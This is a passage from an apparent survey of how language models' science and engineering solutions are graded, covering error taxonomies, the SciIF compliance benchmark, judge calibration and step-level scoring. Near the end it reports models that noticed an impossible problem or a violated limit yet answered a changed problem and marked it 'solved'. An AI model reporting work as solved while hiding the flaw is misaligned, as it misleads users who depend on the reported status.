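| Assumption | The solver uses 10⁷ cycles without comment | "The problem specifies 10⁷ cycles" |
| Applicability | The solver applies the pendulum formula without mentioning the angle | "At 40° the formula is accurate to 0.1%" |
| Units | 101.3 × 22.4, with no units | 101.3 Pa × 22.4 m³ |
| Symbols | μ appears without a definition | "μ is the electron's mass", after μ = mM/(m + M) |

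A false statement is a step error, but an omission is not always one. Physicists leave out a great deal when they write for each other, and nobody would object to a pendulum solution that didn't mention a starting angle of 2°. But a reader can't tell from the page whether the solver considered the angle and found it small enough or never thought about it.

Evaluators treat omissions in opposite ways. Yeadon and colleagues' annotators let a missing justification pass if the claim was plausible. Su and colleagues tell their judges not to fill in missing evidence, so a solver that doesn't show a required check fails it. The same solution could therefore pass in one study and fail in the other. Under Su and colleagues' rule, even the best of 15 models showed that its method applied in only about a third of the cases where they asked for this.

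*PhysMaster* (2025), which presents an AI system for physics research, uses a marking guide that classes a required part as a conceptual or analytical error if it is wrong and as a "coverage" error if it is completely absent. Coverage applies only to parts that the problem explicitly requests. Few textbook problems ask the solver to show that the formula applies, so a missing applicability check would usually not count as an error.

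The boundary between an omission and an error can also depend on how precisely the solver states the answer. The true period of the pendulum at 40° is 2.069 seconds, so a solver who answers "about 2 seconds" is right and has only left out the reason for rounding, while one who answers "2.006 seconds" is wrong. A model can therefore turn an omission into an error just by printing every digit its calculation produces.

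### What the error counts record

Several groups have sorted models' mistakes in physics and engineering by type, and CMPhysBench has separate categories for units, notation and approximations. Wang, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the wrong answers from 17 models and asked it to choose one or more causes for each from a list of eight. The table adds up their counts for all the models.

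| Cause | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept or physical model | 3,763 | 58.1% |
| Mathematical or logical mistake | 1,672 | 25.8% |
| Broken or incomplete output | 420 | 6.5% |
| Misunderstood task | 411 | 6.3% |
| Inconsistent notation | 93 | 1.4% |
| Irrelevant content | 58 | 0.9% |
| Units or dimensions | 49 | 0.8% |
| Invalid approximation or assumption | 10 | 0.2% |

Faults in units, notation and approximations together account for only 2.3% of the 6,476 labels. If the labels are right, these faults seldom explain a wrong answer to these problems.

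But the categories overlap. The instructions to GPT-4o give using the small-angle formula at a large angle as an example of an invalid approximation, and using Newton's mechanics at speeds where relativity matters as an example of a conceptual error. Both errors apply a formula outside its range. Nobody can tell how many of the 3,763 conceptual errors were of this kind, but even 1% would be nearly four times the total for approximations. Similarly, o3's lifetime calculation is labelled a mathematical or logical mistake, but it could just as well be a mistake about what a symbol meant.

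GPT-4o also assigned few labels. In the paper, o3 solved at most 29% of the 520 problems, so it got about 370 or more wrong, but its errors received only 296 labels. GPT-4o probably often failed to record a unit slip when the same solution contained a more serious mistake. It had failed most of these problems itself, so it was not an ideal judge of why other models failed them. The published counts may also contain a copying error, because o3-mini and o4-mini have identical figures in seven of the eight categories. Leaving out either model hardly changes the shares.

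Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compiled *PhysElite*, a collection of 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems, and sorted 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 into six categories. They attributed 25% to misapplied physical laws and 6% to purely numerical errors. In one example, the model took "rope tension is zero" to mean that the whole system was in free fall, and so missed one of the two solutions. Xu and colleagues count this false assumption as a misapplied law.

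The low figure for numerical errors may be due more to the problems than to the model. Two-thirds of the problems in PhysElite require a formula as the answer, and only about one in eight requires a number. A solver who works in symbols throughout has few chances to make errors such as confusing kilopascals with pascals.

*UGPhysics* (2025) had people sort 100 wrong answers by OpenAI's o1-mini to undergraduate problems by type of error. The main categories were flawed reasoning, lack of knowledge and incorrect application. Errors in assumptions, ranges of validity, units or symbols could each fit at least one of these categories, so the study can't show how common each of the four was.

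Wrong assumptions are more prominent in engineering. Wasiq and colleagues ran a pilot study in which Gemini 2.0 Flash solved problems with diagrams, another model listed its errors, and people inspected the lists. In heat and mass transfer, they counted 31 wrong or unjustified assumptions, compared with 45 arithmetic errors. Gemini often confused a steady state, in which temperatures no longer change, with one in which they still do. In fluid mechanics, they counted 31 uses of a wrong formula and 31 errors about boundary conditions, such as how fast a fluid moves where it touches a wall.

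The paper doesn't give the number of solutions examined, so these counts aren't rates. But the full benchmark has only 96 problems on heat and mass transfer, and the pilot used a subset. If the model solved each problem once, it made on average at least one faulty assumption for every three problems. Some of these assumptions may have been true, because "wrong or unjustified" also covers assumptions that merely lacked a reason.

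*Using Large Language Models for Solving Thermodynamic Problems* (2025) has a narrower category, which covers assumptions that are invalid and don't fit the problem. It tested models on 22 problems, 13 simple and nine advanced. On the advanced problems, wrong assumptions and confusion about the context were the most important errors for every model. This study is the closest of these to chemistry, but 22 problems are too few to support a general rate. None of the studies gives a separate count for chemistry.

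*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern. The benchmark has 150 engineering problem templates, each of which can generate many versions with different numbers. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models, and calculation slips were the most common cause of error for every model. The experts had to choose the first category that applied from a list that put conceptual errors before calculation slips, so an answer with both faults counted as conceptual, which makes the result more convincing.

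The problems probably explain much of the difference. Gull and colleagues' templates resemble exam questions and compute the answer from values they generate, so a solver needs to assume little about missing data. Conceptual errors were also rarer on the easy problems than on the harder ones.

In some of the templates, changing the numbers can change the physical regime, so the solver needs a different equation. A model that always uses the same formula will get some versions right and others wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the highest accuracy, solved all 15 versions of 90% of the templates, while gpt-oss-20b, the weakest model, did so for 31%. These figures don't measure how often models fail to check whether a formula applies, because a calculation error in a single version also lowers them.

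The studies also classify faults differently. PhysMaster's guide treats an unjustified assumption as conceptual and a faulty unit conversion as analytical. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) has one category for answers that don't follow the instructions, including those that use approximations the problem didn't request, and another for "strong-prior" errors, in which a model replaces the problem's own conditions with a more familiar result. It gives each wrong answer only one label, for the decisive cause. Because the schemes differ so much, adding up their figures would produce a meaningless total.

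### Faults behind correct answers

Nearly all of these counts cover only wrong answers. For example, *Symbolic or Numerical?* sorts the solutions that its 5% rule rejects, so it would examine a pendulum solution at 60° but not the same solution at 40°. It would also miss the two unit errors in the gas problem. A low count of unit errors among wrong answers is therefore weak evidence about how many correct answers contain them.

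Gull and colleagues planted a misstated rule in each of 60 solutions with correct answers to test whether graders would notice. None of their automatic checks flagged any of the 60, and each of four language models used as judges identified at most about a third of the planted rules as errors. The automatic checks compare numbers, and they ignore units when looking for intermediate results, so they would accept 101.3 Pa where the reference derivation has 101.3 kPa. The test does not measure how often models make such errors.

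Yeadon and colleagues checked the derivations behind correct answers and found 24 faulty ones, but they didn't count errors in units, symbols and assumptions separately. In a pilot study, six annotators had also recorded the type of each error, but about three-quarters of their 98 judgements fell into two of the categories, and the researchers dropped the question. The other 130 derivations with correct answers counted as free of error, but under the study's rules they could still have left out any number of assumptions and checks.

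None of the studies here reports how often models reach correct answers in science despite a missing applicability check, an unstated assumption, inconsistent units or a symbol that changes meaning. The closest evidence on missing checks comes from mathematics, where Mang and colleagues found that unchecked operations were the most common flaw behind Qwen3-4B's correct answers.

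## Scoring whether conditions are stated and checked

Su and colleagues designed SciIF (scientific instruction following) to catch these faults even when the answer is right. It scores each solution separately for a correct answer and for compliance, so a solution can pass on one and fail on the other. Compliance depends on whether the written solution shows the required evidence, such as units, assumptions and checks.

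The test set has 334 university-level problems in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Another 910 problems are for training. About 70% of the collection comes from textbooks.

### What a solution has to show

Each problem has one or more requirements, which Su and colleagues call constraints. The constraints come from a fixed list of ten, grouped into three families.

| Family | Constraint | Evidence the solution must contain |
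|---|---|---|
| Condition | Assumptions | A key assumption, its effect on the method, and the step that relies on it |
| Condition | Boundary conditions | The conditions given in the problem, and at least one check that the result satisfies them |
| Condition | Applicability range | The approximation or model used, the range where it holds, and how it fails outside that range |
| Condition | Units | Units at first use, consistent units throughout, and a short unit check on the result |
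| Terminology | Terms shared between fields | The intended meaning, a meaning that is not intended, and where the solution uses the term |
| Terminology | Terms within a field | A plain definition and a formal criterion, applied in one step |
| Terminology | Symbols and constants | Definitions of the symbols in the result, constants with their units, and no symbol drift |
| Terminology | Variable naming | One symbol for each quantity throughout |
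| Process | Numerical methods | The algorithm, its update rule, and at least one iteration with numbers |
| Process | Experimental methods | A procedure someone could carry out, and the effect of uncertainty on the result |

Before accepting a problem, Su and colleagues checked that it was well posed, that the reference answer was right and that each constraint mattered to the problem. The reference solution also had to contain all the required evidence, so every problem has at least one solution that should pass. An expert in the field then reviewed the problem.

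The models' prompt lists the evidence the judges will look for on each constraint, with a warning that a solution missing any of it is non-compliant. It also includes an instruction to work the evidence into the solution and not to present it as a checklist.

### From a solution to two marks

The audit first uses a program to apply fixed rules where it can, such as comparing two numbers or looking for a required unit. If no rule applies, or the program can't reach a reliable verdict, the audit uses two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

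The two judges look at one constraint at a time and answer yes or no for each piece of evidence. They may not infer anything that is missing. If the solution reports a check, they must verify that the check is correct and agrees with the rest of the working. A constraint passes only if both judges pass it, and a solution is compliant only if every constraint passes. Correctness is audited separately, without regard to the constraints.

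Suppose a problem asks for the pH of acetic acid at a concentration C of 0.50 mol/L, and gives the acid's dissociation constant, Kₐ, as 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The problem has two constraints, applicability range and units. A model writes

[H⁺] = √(KₐC) = √(1.8 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.50) = 3.0 × 10⁻³, so pH = 2.52

The answer is correct, but the solution fails both constraints. The formula applies only when a small part of the acid splits into ions, and the solution doesn't state this condition or show that it holds here. The numbers also have no units.

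To pass on applicability, the model could add that the formula works when less than about 5% of the acid splits, and that the share here is 0.0030/0.50, or 0.6%. It would also have to describe how the formula fails, for example that at 10⁻⁵ mol/L the formula predicts that more acid splits than the solution contains. To pass on units, the model could give C and Kₐ in mol/L and point out that the square root of their product is also in mol/L. A solution that added everything except this unit check would still be non-compliant.

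### Correct far more often than compliant

Su and colleagues tested 15 models, including the leading models of late 2025. The best answered more than 80% of the problems correctly, but on the 274 problems with more than one constraint, the highest compliance rate was 29.6%. If a model solves 80% of these problems and complies on 30%, then on at least half of them its solution is correct but lacks some of the required evidence.

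The scores vary a great deal between constraints. The published percentages imply the number of problems in each row of the table.

| Constraint | Problems | GPT-5.2 | Best of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability range | 98 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Units | 120 | 38.3% | 45.8% |
| Symbols and constants | 102 | 41.2% | 53.9% |
| Terms shared between fields | 105 | 52.4% | 70.5% |
| Assumptions | 101 | 65.3% | 71.3% |
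| Variable naming | 145 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Boundary conditions | 119 | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Terms within a field | 116 | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| Numerical methods | 17 | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Experimental methods | 17 | 94.1% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.2 did best on the two rows where the problem asked for a procedure, but each row covers only 17 problems. It did worst on applicability range, which requires three pieces of evidence. A solution with a unit after every number still fails the units constraint if it doesn't include a unit check.

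GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed none of the 120 units constraints and none of the 119 on boundary conditions. A model that can do university physics very likely uses units correctly at least some of the time, so these zeros probably have more to do with what it wrote down than with errors in its work.

### The fall from two constraints to five

GPT-5.2 met both constraints on 55.2% of the problems with two, but met all five on only 5.9% of the problems with five. Some of this drop is expected, because each added constraint is another chance to fail. If the constraints were independent and equally hard, the two-constraint result would imply that the model met each one about 74% of the time, since 0.743² is 0.552. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to more constraints.

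| Constraints | Problems | GPT-5.2's compliance | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 | 55.2% | 55% |
| 3 | 134 | 29.9% | 41% |
| 4 | 48 | 14.6% | 30% |
| 5 | 34 | 5.9% | 23% |

GPT-5.2's compliance fell faster than it would have if the constraints were independent. To produce the last figure, the chance of passing each constraint would have to drop from 74% to about 57%. Su and colleagues call this decline "compositional collapse" and attribute it to the difficulty of tracking several requirements during one derivation.

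That may be right, but the problems with five constraints could also include more of the hard constraints. At GPT-5.2's average rates, a solution would satisfy the constraints on both boundary conditions and terms within a field about 61% of the time, but those on both applicability range and units only 13% of the time. The paper does not show which constraints occur together at each level.

The length limit could matter too. Su and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per response, and a solution with five sets of evidence needs the most room. If the limit included the model's hidden reasoning, it may have cut some solutions short. The last row covers only 34 problems, so 5.9% is two problems.

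Errors by the judges also contribute to the fall. If each of the two judges wrongly rejected 5% of good evidence, independently of the other, both would accept good evidence for a constraint about 90% of the time. A perfect solution would then pass 81% of the time with two constraints and only 60% with five.

GPT-5.2's four percentages correspond to 32, 40, 7 and 2 problems, which add up to 81 of 274 and match the 29.6% reported as the best result. Several other models have percentages that don't convert to whole numbers of problems. GPT-5.1's 52.8% on pairs, for instance, would be 30.6 of the 58 problems. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-235b passed almost the same share of individual constraints, about 25% and 24%, yet their compliance on pairs was 33.6% and 13.8%. Averaging over repeated runs could produce fractions of a problem, but the paper mentions no such runs. Its comparison of how steeply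 different models' scores fall is therefore less reliable than the result for GPT-5.2.

### Bringing two judges into line

At first, the two judges applied different standards. GPT-5.1 gave a score of 68.7%, while Gemini 3 Flash gave 88.0%. For example, one judge might accept a numerical error of 0.1 while the other allowed at most 0.01. Su and colleagues then wrote explicit thresholds into the prompt, using a set of examples that they kept out of the reported results. The scores changed to 79.1% and 81.4%, reducing the gap from 19.3 points to 2.3.

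The judges could have similar averages and still disagree on individual solutions. With these two scores, they could disagree on as many as 39.5% of the cases, if they never rejected the same one. Su and colleagues used a separate check of 50 problems to improve the prompt. In 19 of those problems, the judges disagreed about at least one constraint.

One of those disagreements was about a biology problem with two concentrations of a substrate, the substance on which an enzyme acts. Both judges accepted the calculation. But the model had defined the substrate symbol only in general, without declaring S₁ and S₂ separately with their units, and the judges disagreed on whether that was enough. The revised rule requires separate declarations unless the solution explains how the numbered symbols relate to the general one. This makes the verdict more consistent, though the missing declarations would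 have confused few biologists.

Su and colleagues also describe how people should decide whether an answer matches the reference. They do not report how often human experts agree with the judges about compliance. The calibration therefore shows that the two models apply more similar standards, but not that experts would choose those standards.

### Training a small model to comply

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 910 training problems to see whether a model could learn to comply. They first trained it to imitate the reference solutions, then used reinforcement learning on its own solutions, with 70% of the reward for compliance and 30% for a correct answer.

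| Version of Qwen3-8B | Compliance | Correctness | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1% | 24.3% | 80.4% |
| After imitation | 3.1% | 30.2% | 81.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 31.7% | 83.2% |

IFEval is a general test of whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. Reinforcement learning raised the number of correct responses from 435 to 450 out of 541. The trained model passed 48 prompts that the original had failed, so it must also have failed 33 that the original had passed.

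The paper's table of results gives correctness after reinforcement learning as 31.7%, but an appendix gives a rise from 24.3% to only 25.7%. On 334 problems, that is a gain of either 25 correct answers or five. If 25.7% is right, the second stage undid most of the gain from imitation.

The paper's figure of 2.1% for the original model's compliance is also in doubt. According to the paper's other figures, the model complied on 5.0% of the 60 problems with one constraint and on none of the rest, which is three problems in 334, or 0.9%.

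Su and colleagues also report that imitation raised the model's score on MMLU physics from 68% to 76% and on biology from 61% to 67%, while chemistry fell from 61% to 58%. The scores are all whole percentages, so each subject may have been tested with only 100 questions, and an eight-point gain on a sample that small could easily be chance. The labels in a worked example suggest that the compared models had also trained on 750 MMLU questions, which makes it harder to know what SciIF contributed.

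### Writing a check down and acting on it

A low compliance score may reflect how a model writes more than how it reasons. The short acetic acid solution is sound chemistry, and many teachers would give it full marks. Some of the required evidence would look odd in an expert's work. For example, a chemist solving a battery problem might have to explain that "cell" doesn't mean a living cell.

Su and colleagues concede much of this, writing that failures are "often driven by missing explicit evidence, not necessarily by incorrect scientific reasoning". They also designed a looser marking scheme to test whether omissions cause most of the low scores, but they report no SciIF results from it. Such results could not have settled the question, because the scheme excuses only secondary pieces of evidence, and a solution that leaves out a main one still fails.

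They reply that other scientists must be able to audit a result, so a solution that leaves out the evidence is incomplete even if the reasoning behind it was sound. This is a good reason to score compliance, especially since the prompt asked for each piece of evidence. If a solution states that 0.6% of the acid splits, an engineer can confirm the approximation in seconds, but without that line the engineer first has to notice that an approximation was made.

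Compliance scores measure how well a model documents its work, which it can learn to do without becoming much better at science. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B passed 24.5% of the constraints on symbols and constants, up from 5.9% and close to the 27.5% that OpenAI's o3 passed. But Qwen3-8B still got at least two-thirds of the problems wrong.

A model may also write down a check and then ignore it. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 72 physical mechanisms, most of them atmospheric, using matched problems in which a standard formula either holds or fails. For example, the extra heating from a small rise in carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the rise. For a doubling, the same rule gives 5.35 watts per square metre, but the correct figure is 3.71.

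When asked alongside each problem whether the standard formula applied, DeepSeek V4 Flash said no for 32% of the problems where the formula fails and 6% of those where it holds, so it could partly distinguish the two. But it made little use of this judgement in its answers. Among its wrong answers to problems where the formula fails, 52% matched the formula's result when the model had said the formula applied, and 53% did when it had said the formula did not apply. Asking models to judge the formula first and giving them that judgement before they solved the problem changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

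SciIF requires a solution's checks to agree with its working, so the judges should reject a solution that declares a formula invalid and then uses it. They may not always notice, however. In Gull and colleagues' test, language models acting as judges missed most of the misstated rules planted in otherwise correct solutions.

Engineering problems with an impossible premise show more clearly what models do after noticing a fault. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each in a valid and an impossible version. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that the beam's left end moved down by 2.84 mm, but the other data imply that it lifts by 3.49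 mm.

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge contradicted the model of the bed, solved the problem without the gauge reading, and reported it as solved. Fable 5.1 and two other recent models together received 90 impossible problems and failed to reject 12. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 went on to answer a corrected problem. These warnings appeared only in the text, so software that read only the status would have missed them. This supports Su and colleagues' case for reading what the model wrote.

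Sometimes a model's failure to check a condition is a real fault. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested models on beams and turbine disks with loads and speeds set at known distances from the point of collapse or bursting. Claude Opus 5 correctly calculated the limit in all ten separate tests, but it rejected only one of 20 beams loaded past collapse. Three of the four quantities requested for each beam still had valid answers, which may have made the model more likely to answer.

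Yang and Wang sorted 74 replies in which Opus 5 and two other models with the same weakness accepted an impossible design. Of these, 27 stated or printed the violation but still reported the problem as solved. Another 29 answered a changed version of the problem. The remaining 18 showed no sign that the model had compared the load or speed with the limit. Those 18 were wrong as well as poorly documented, because the design they accepted could not exist.

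When Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 only whether new designs were feasible, it rejected every impossible one and accepted every valid one. So it could check feasibility, but when asked for a full solution, it often didn't check or didn't act on the result. The newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol did better, rejecting all 70 impossible designs in the main tests and raising no false alarms.

Strong models may also choose the right formula without explaining why. Ran and colleagues report that leading models scored 97% to 99% on a related set of 46 problems where the usual method fails, when they could reason at length before answering. If such a model leaves out an applicability check, it is much less likely than a weaker model to have used the wrong formula, but a compliance score treats both omissions the same.

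### Other ways to score a missing condition

Several later benchmarks take conditions into account without adopting SciIF's all-or-nothing rule. PhysElite, by Xu and colleagues, scores the answer and the derivation separately. A step that uses the right idea but omits a condition gets half credit, so a single omission doesn't make the whole solution fail. The acetic acid solution would probably do much better under this scheme.

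*SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the outcomes of experiments, uses a list of yes-or-no flags. One applies to answers that present a conclusion as robust without mentioning the experiment's known limitations, and another to answers that state an uncertain outcome as fact. Each flag has a prerequisite, and the first applies only if the experiment has clear limitations or sources of error. This reduces the incentive to add routine warnings where they aren't needed.

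Benchmark makers can also choose problems in which a missed check changes the answer. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) does this for statistics with P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. A model receives a hypothesis and a dataset and has to choose a statistical test. It then reports a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as these if there were no real effect, and decides whether the effect is significant.

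In one task, GPT-5.4 had to determine whether tumour samples with more mutations also tend to have a higher share of cancer cells. A few extreme data points make the two look strongly related. GPT-5.4 noticed these points but still used linear regression, which they can easily distort, and reported a significant link. A rank-based test, which extreme values affect much less, finds no significant link.

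Miao and colleagues score the p-value and the decision, so GPT-5.4 got no credit for noticing the problem. Scoring this way avoids the question of how much a model should write down, but it works only when the wrong method gives a noticeably different result. A model that chose the rank test by default, without looking at the data, would also get full marks.

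## Scoring the steps of a derivation

Evaluators have also tried marking the derivation itself. A grader can look for the first false step, count the intermediate results that a correct solution should contain, or award points from a marking scheme. One small problem shows how these methods differ. A 2 kg block starts from rest and slides 5 m down a frictionless slope of 30°. The solver has to find its final speed, taking g as 9.8 m/s². The standard solution has three steps:

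1. The block drops by 5 × sin 30° = 2.5 m.
2. It gains 2 × 9.8 × 2.5 = 49 J of kinetic energy.
3. Since ½ × 2 × v² = 49, its speed v is 7 m/s.

### Finding the first false step

Suppose a model uses cos 30° instead of sin 30°. It gets a drop of 4.33 m, an energy of 84.9 J and a speed of 9.2 m/s. Step 1 is clearly wrong, but graders could disagree about step 2. The energy is wrong for this block, yet it follows correctly from the height in step 1. Step 3 has the same problem. In a solution with 20 steps, an error in the first could leave graders unsure how to mark the other 19.

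This difficulty does not arise when the grader only has to give the number of the first false step in a solution, or −1 if it finds none. ProcessBench used this rule for mathematics, and *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to science and logic.

A benchmark could turn this number into a score by passing only solutions without an error, or by giving credit for the steps before the first error. The solution with the cosine would get no credit under either rule. A model that got the first two steps right but forgot the ½ in the third would get 2/3 under the second rule. That fraction depends on how the solution is divided into steps, and models divide their work very unevenly. Sun and colleagues had a language model insert the breaks to make the steps more uniform.

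LSR-Ben tests the graders themselves. Fifteen models wrote its 3,595 solutions, 1,582 of which are to problems in physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, and people marked the first error, if any, in each. Sun and colleagues calculate a grader's accuracy separately for flawed and sound solutions, then take the harmonic mean of the two, called the F1 score, so a grader that passes everything gets zero. If a grader finds the exact error in 40% of the flawed solutions and passes 90% of the sound ones, its F1 is 2 × 40 × 90/(40 + 90), or about 55.

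The table gives F1 scores for three general models that could reason at length before answering, and for the best process reward model, a type of model trained specifically to score steps. The mathematics column comes from ProcessBench.

| Grader | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 69.2 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 67.2 | 52.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 |
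| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 81.0 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 51.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 48.7 | 40.8 | 33.6 | 46.2 |

All four did worse in science, and the specialist, trained only on mathematics, did much worse. Part of the drop is probably due to the length of the solutions. Those in LSR-Ben average almost 14 steps, compared with about seven in ProcessBench, and a longer solution gives a grader more chances to make a mistake.

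Chemistry may be hard for general models because 46.5% of the first errors in chemistry solutions were calculation errors. When Sun and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, the four best general models missed calculation errors more often than any other type. They also flagged a correct step before the first error in 28.6% of all flawed solutions.

LSR-Ben doesn't rank the models that wrote the solutions, so it can't show how first-error marking would change their order. *The Open Proof Corpus* gives some idea, since o3 fell well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro once the judges required a valid proof.

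In principle, first-error marking is fair to unusual methods. A solver could find the block's acceleration, 9.8 × sin 30° = 4.9 m/s², and use v² = 2 × 4.9 × 5 = 49. The solution doesn't use energy conservation, but it passes because it has no false step.

The main expense is the labels. Three people with a relevant degree annotated each science solution, with up to two more rounds if they disagreed. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the solutions, mostly because no two annotators agreed or because the annotators found no error in a solution with a wrong answer. Each annotation took about ten minutes and cost $2. At those rates, the first round alone would have cost about $25,000 and taken more than 2,000 hours. The labels apply only to these solutions, so scoring a new model's work requires either new labels or an automatic grader. The table shows how much such graders still miss.

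A grader can also score each later step on whether it is correct and, separately, whether it follows from the steps before it. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, where they call the second property coherence. The wrong energy of 84.9 J would then be incorrect but coherent. They also assess whether each step is relevant to the problem.

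Do and colleagues give their automatic judge only the question and the earlier steps when it scores a step, so a later result can't influence its verdict. On solutions to competition mathematics problems, withholding the later steps raised GPT-4o's agreement with human labels of correctness from 82.1% to 92.2%. Its agreement on coherence hardly changed, at about 84%. They tested only mathematics, with only 100 solutions from each of two collections.

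### Counting the intermediate results

A program can do more of the marking if it is given a list of what a correct derivation should contain. The EngTrace benchmark, by Gull and colleagues, generates engineering problems from templates. Each template computes the answer and the intermediate values, which the benchmark calls milestones. For the sliding block, the milestones would be 2.5 m, 49 J and 7 m/s.

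Each response gets two scores. The score for the final answer is 1 if every required part is right, 0.5 if only some parts are, and 0 otherwise. The other score is

milestone coverage = milestones reached / milestones in the reference derivation

The solution that omits the ½ in the last step would get 0 under final-answer scoring, the same as a blank page, but 2/3 for coverage.

The program counts a milestone as reached if its value appears anywhere in the response, to within 0.5% and allowing for a change of unit. If it can't find the value, a language model decides whether the response reached the milestone in another form, didn't need it, or missed it. Of these three verdicts, only the first earns credit.

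Gull and colleagues work through a real example in which Qwen3-235B had to calculate the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas. It answered 6.762 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s instead of 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s. The program found one of the seven milestones in the response, and the judge marked two more as reached, two as not needed and two as missed. The response therefore got 0 for its answer and 3/7, or 0.43, for coverage.

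Matching values can give credit by accident. The solver who used acceleration wrote v² = 49, which would match the 49 J milestone even though it is a squared speed. Gull and colleagues estimated how often this happens by comparing wrong answers with the milestones of a different version of the same problem. At most 17.5% of the milestones matched. Wrong answers from the four weakest models covered 46% to 59% of the milestones for their own version, so most of that credit was not accidental. Up to a quarter of those wrong answers contained every milestone.

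### A valid route that scores one third

Coverage also penalizes solvers who skip a milestone because they don't need it. One EngTrace problem describes a flow whose velocity is −xy in the x direction and x² − 2y² in the y direction, and asks for the vorticity at the point (1.3, 1.1). Vorticity measures how fast the fluid is spinning, and equals the rate at which the second expression changes with x minus the rate at which the first changes with y.

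The reference derivation evaluates the two rates at the point, gets 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts them to get 3.9. One model subtracted first, writing 2x − (−x) = 3x, and then calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its method is correct, but 2.6 and −1.3 never appear, so the response reached only one of the three milestones. Its coverage of 1/3 was lower than that of the wrong viscosity answer.

Removing unneeded milestones from the count would give the vorticity solution full marks, but Gull and colleagues decided against it because the judge marks too many milestones as unneeded. When they multiplied 88 milestone values by 1.37, so that the responses no longer contained them, the judge marked 22 as unneeded. But counting every milestone is too strict. Experts who reviewed milestones the judge had marked missing found, in about a third of their readings, that the solver's route didn't need them.

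The results for 11 models show what coverage adds to scoring the final answer alone. The last column gives the share of correct answers in which the program found a displayed calculation whose result doesn't follow from its numbers.

| Model | Final answer | Milestone coverage | Correct answers with a flagged calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 89.9% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 92.2% | 14.3% |
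| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 91.2% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 89.2% | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 81.2% | 14.7% |

DeepSeek falls from first place on the final answer to fifth on coverage, and Claude Sonnet 5 moves up from second to first. About 15% of the 55 pairs of models change order. After Gull and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only 15 pairs differed reliably on coverage, compared with 36 on the final answer, and all 15 were among those 36. Much of the reordering could therefore be chance, though Gull and colleagues conclude that derivations reveal differences that final answers miss.

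The flagged calculations vary more between models. Claude Sonnet 5 displays about 1.6 times as many calculations as DeepSeek but has over 20 times as many flagged answers, a difference that the final answer doesn't show. Most flags are real slips, since experts confirmed 171 of the 189 they could decide on. The program still misses most faulty steps. Even together with a judge that reads each step, it found only 36% of the faulty steps that experts had marked in correct answers.

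Rankings changed more clearly in *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Reasoning Capabilities in Foundation Models* (2025), which has 79 problems with step-by-step references across eight subjects. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest step accuracy despite a lower final-answer score. With so few problems, this is only weak evidence about which model reasons best.

Every milestone score needs a reference derivation, and writing good ones is hard. Three language models screened the 150 EngTrace templates and, after revisions, passed 147. A majority of the human experts then rejected 15 of those 147. Getting three experts to approve every template took six rounds of review. A correct template can produce any number of problems with exact milestones, so each problem takes little work. The method only suits problems whose intermediate results a program can compute, which excludes most research.

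### Graphs of dependent steps

Plain milestone coverage ignores the order of the results and how they depend on each other. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) records these dependencies by turning each reference solution into a graph. Each formula is a point with arrows to the formulas that depend on it, and no path of arrows leads back to its start.

For the frictionless block, the graph would be a single chain from height to energy to speed. On a rough slope, the solver would also have to calculate the energy lost to friction. That calculation would be a separate branch that joins the chain where the solver subtracts the loss. The solver could work out the height and the friction loss in either order, whereas a numbered list would put one before the other.

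Zhao and colleagues compare formulas by fixed rules instead of asking a language model, which makes the marking repeatable. The *PRISM Physics* project page reports that their scores agree better with human experts' scores. But fixed rules can still reject correct work, and grading faults caused most of GPT-5.6-Sol's apparent failures on PRISM-Physics.

A graph also lets a grader credit steps that the solver left out. Anyone who writes the correct energy presumably knew the height, so the grader could count both. This is fairer to people who skip obvious steps, and it would help the vorticity solution. But if the same rule applied to the last formula, a correct answer would earn credit for every step before it, even if the reasoning was wrong. The score would then distinguish only between wrong answers.

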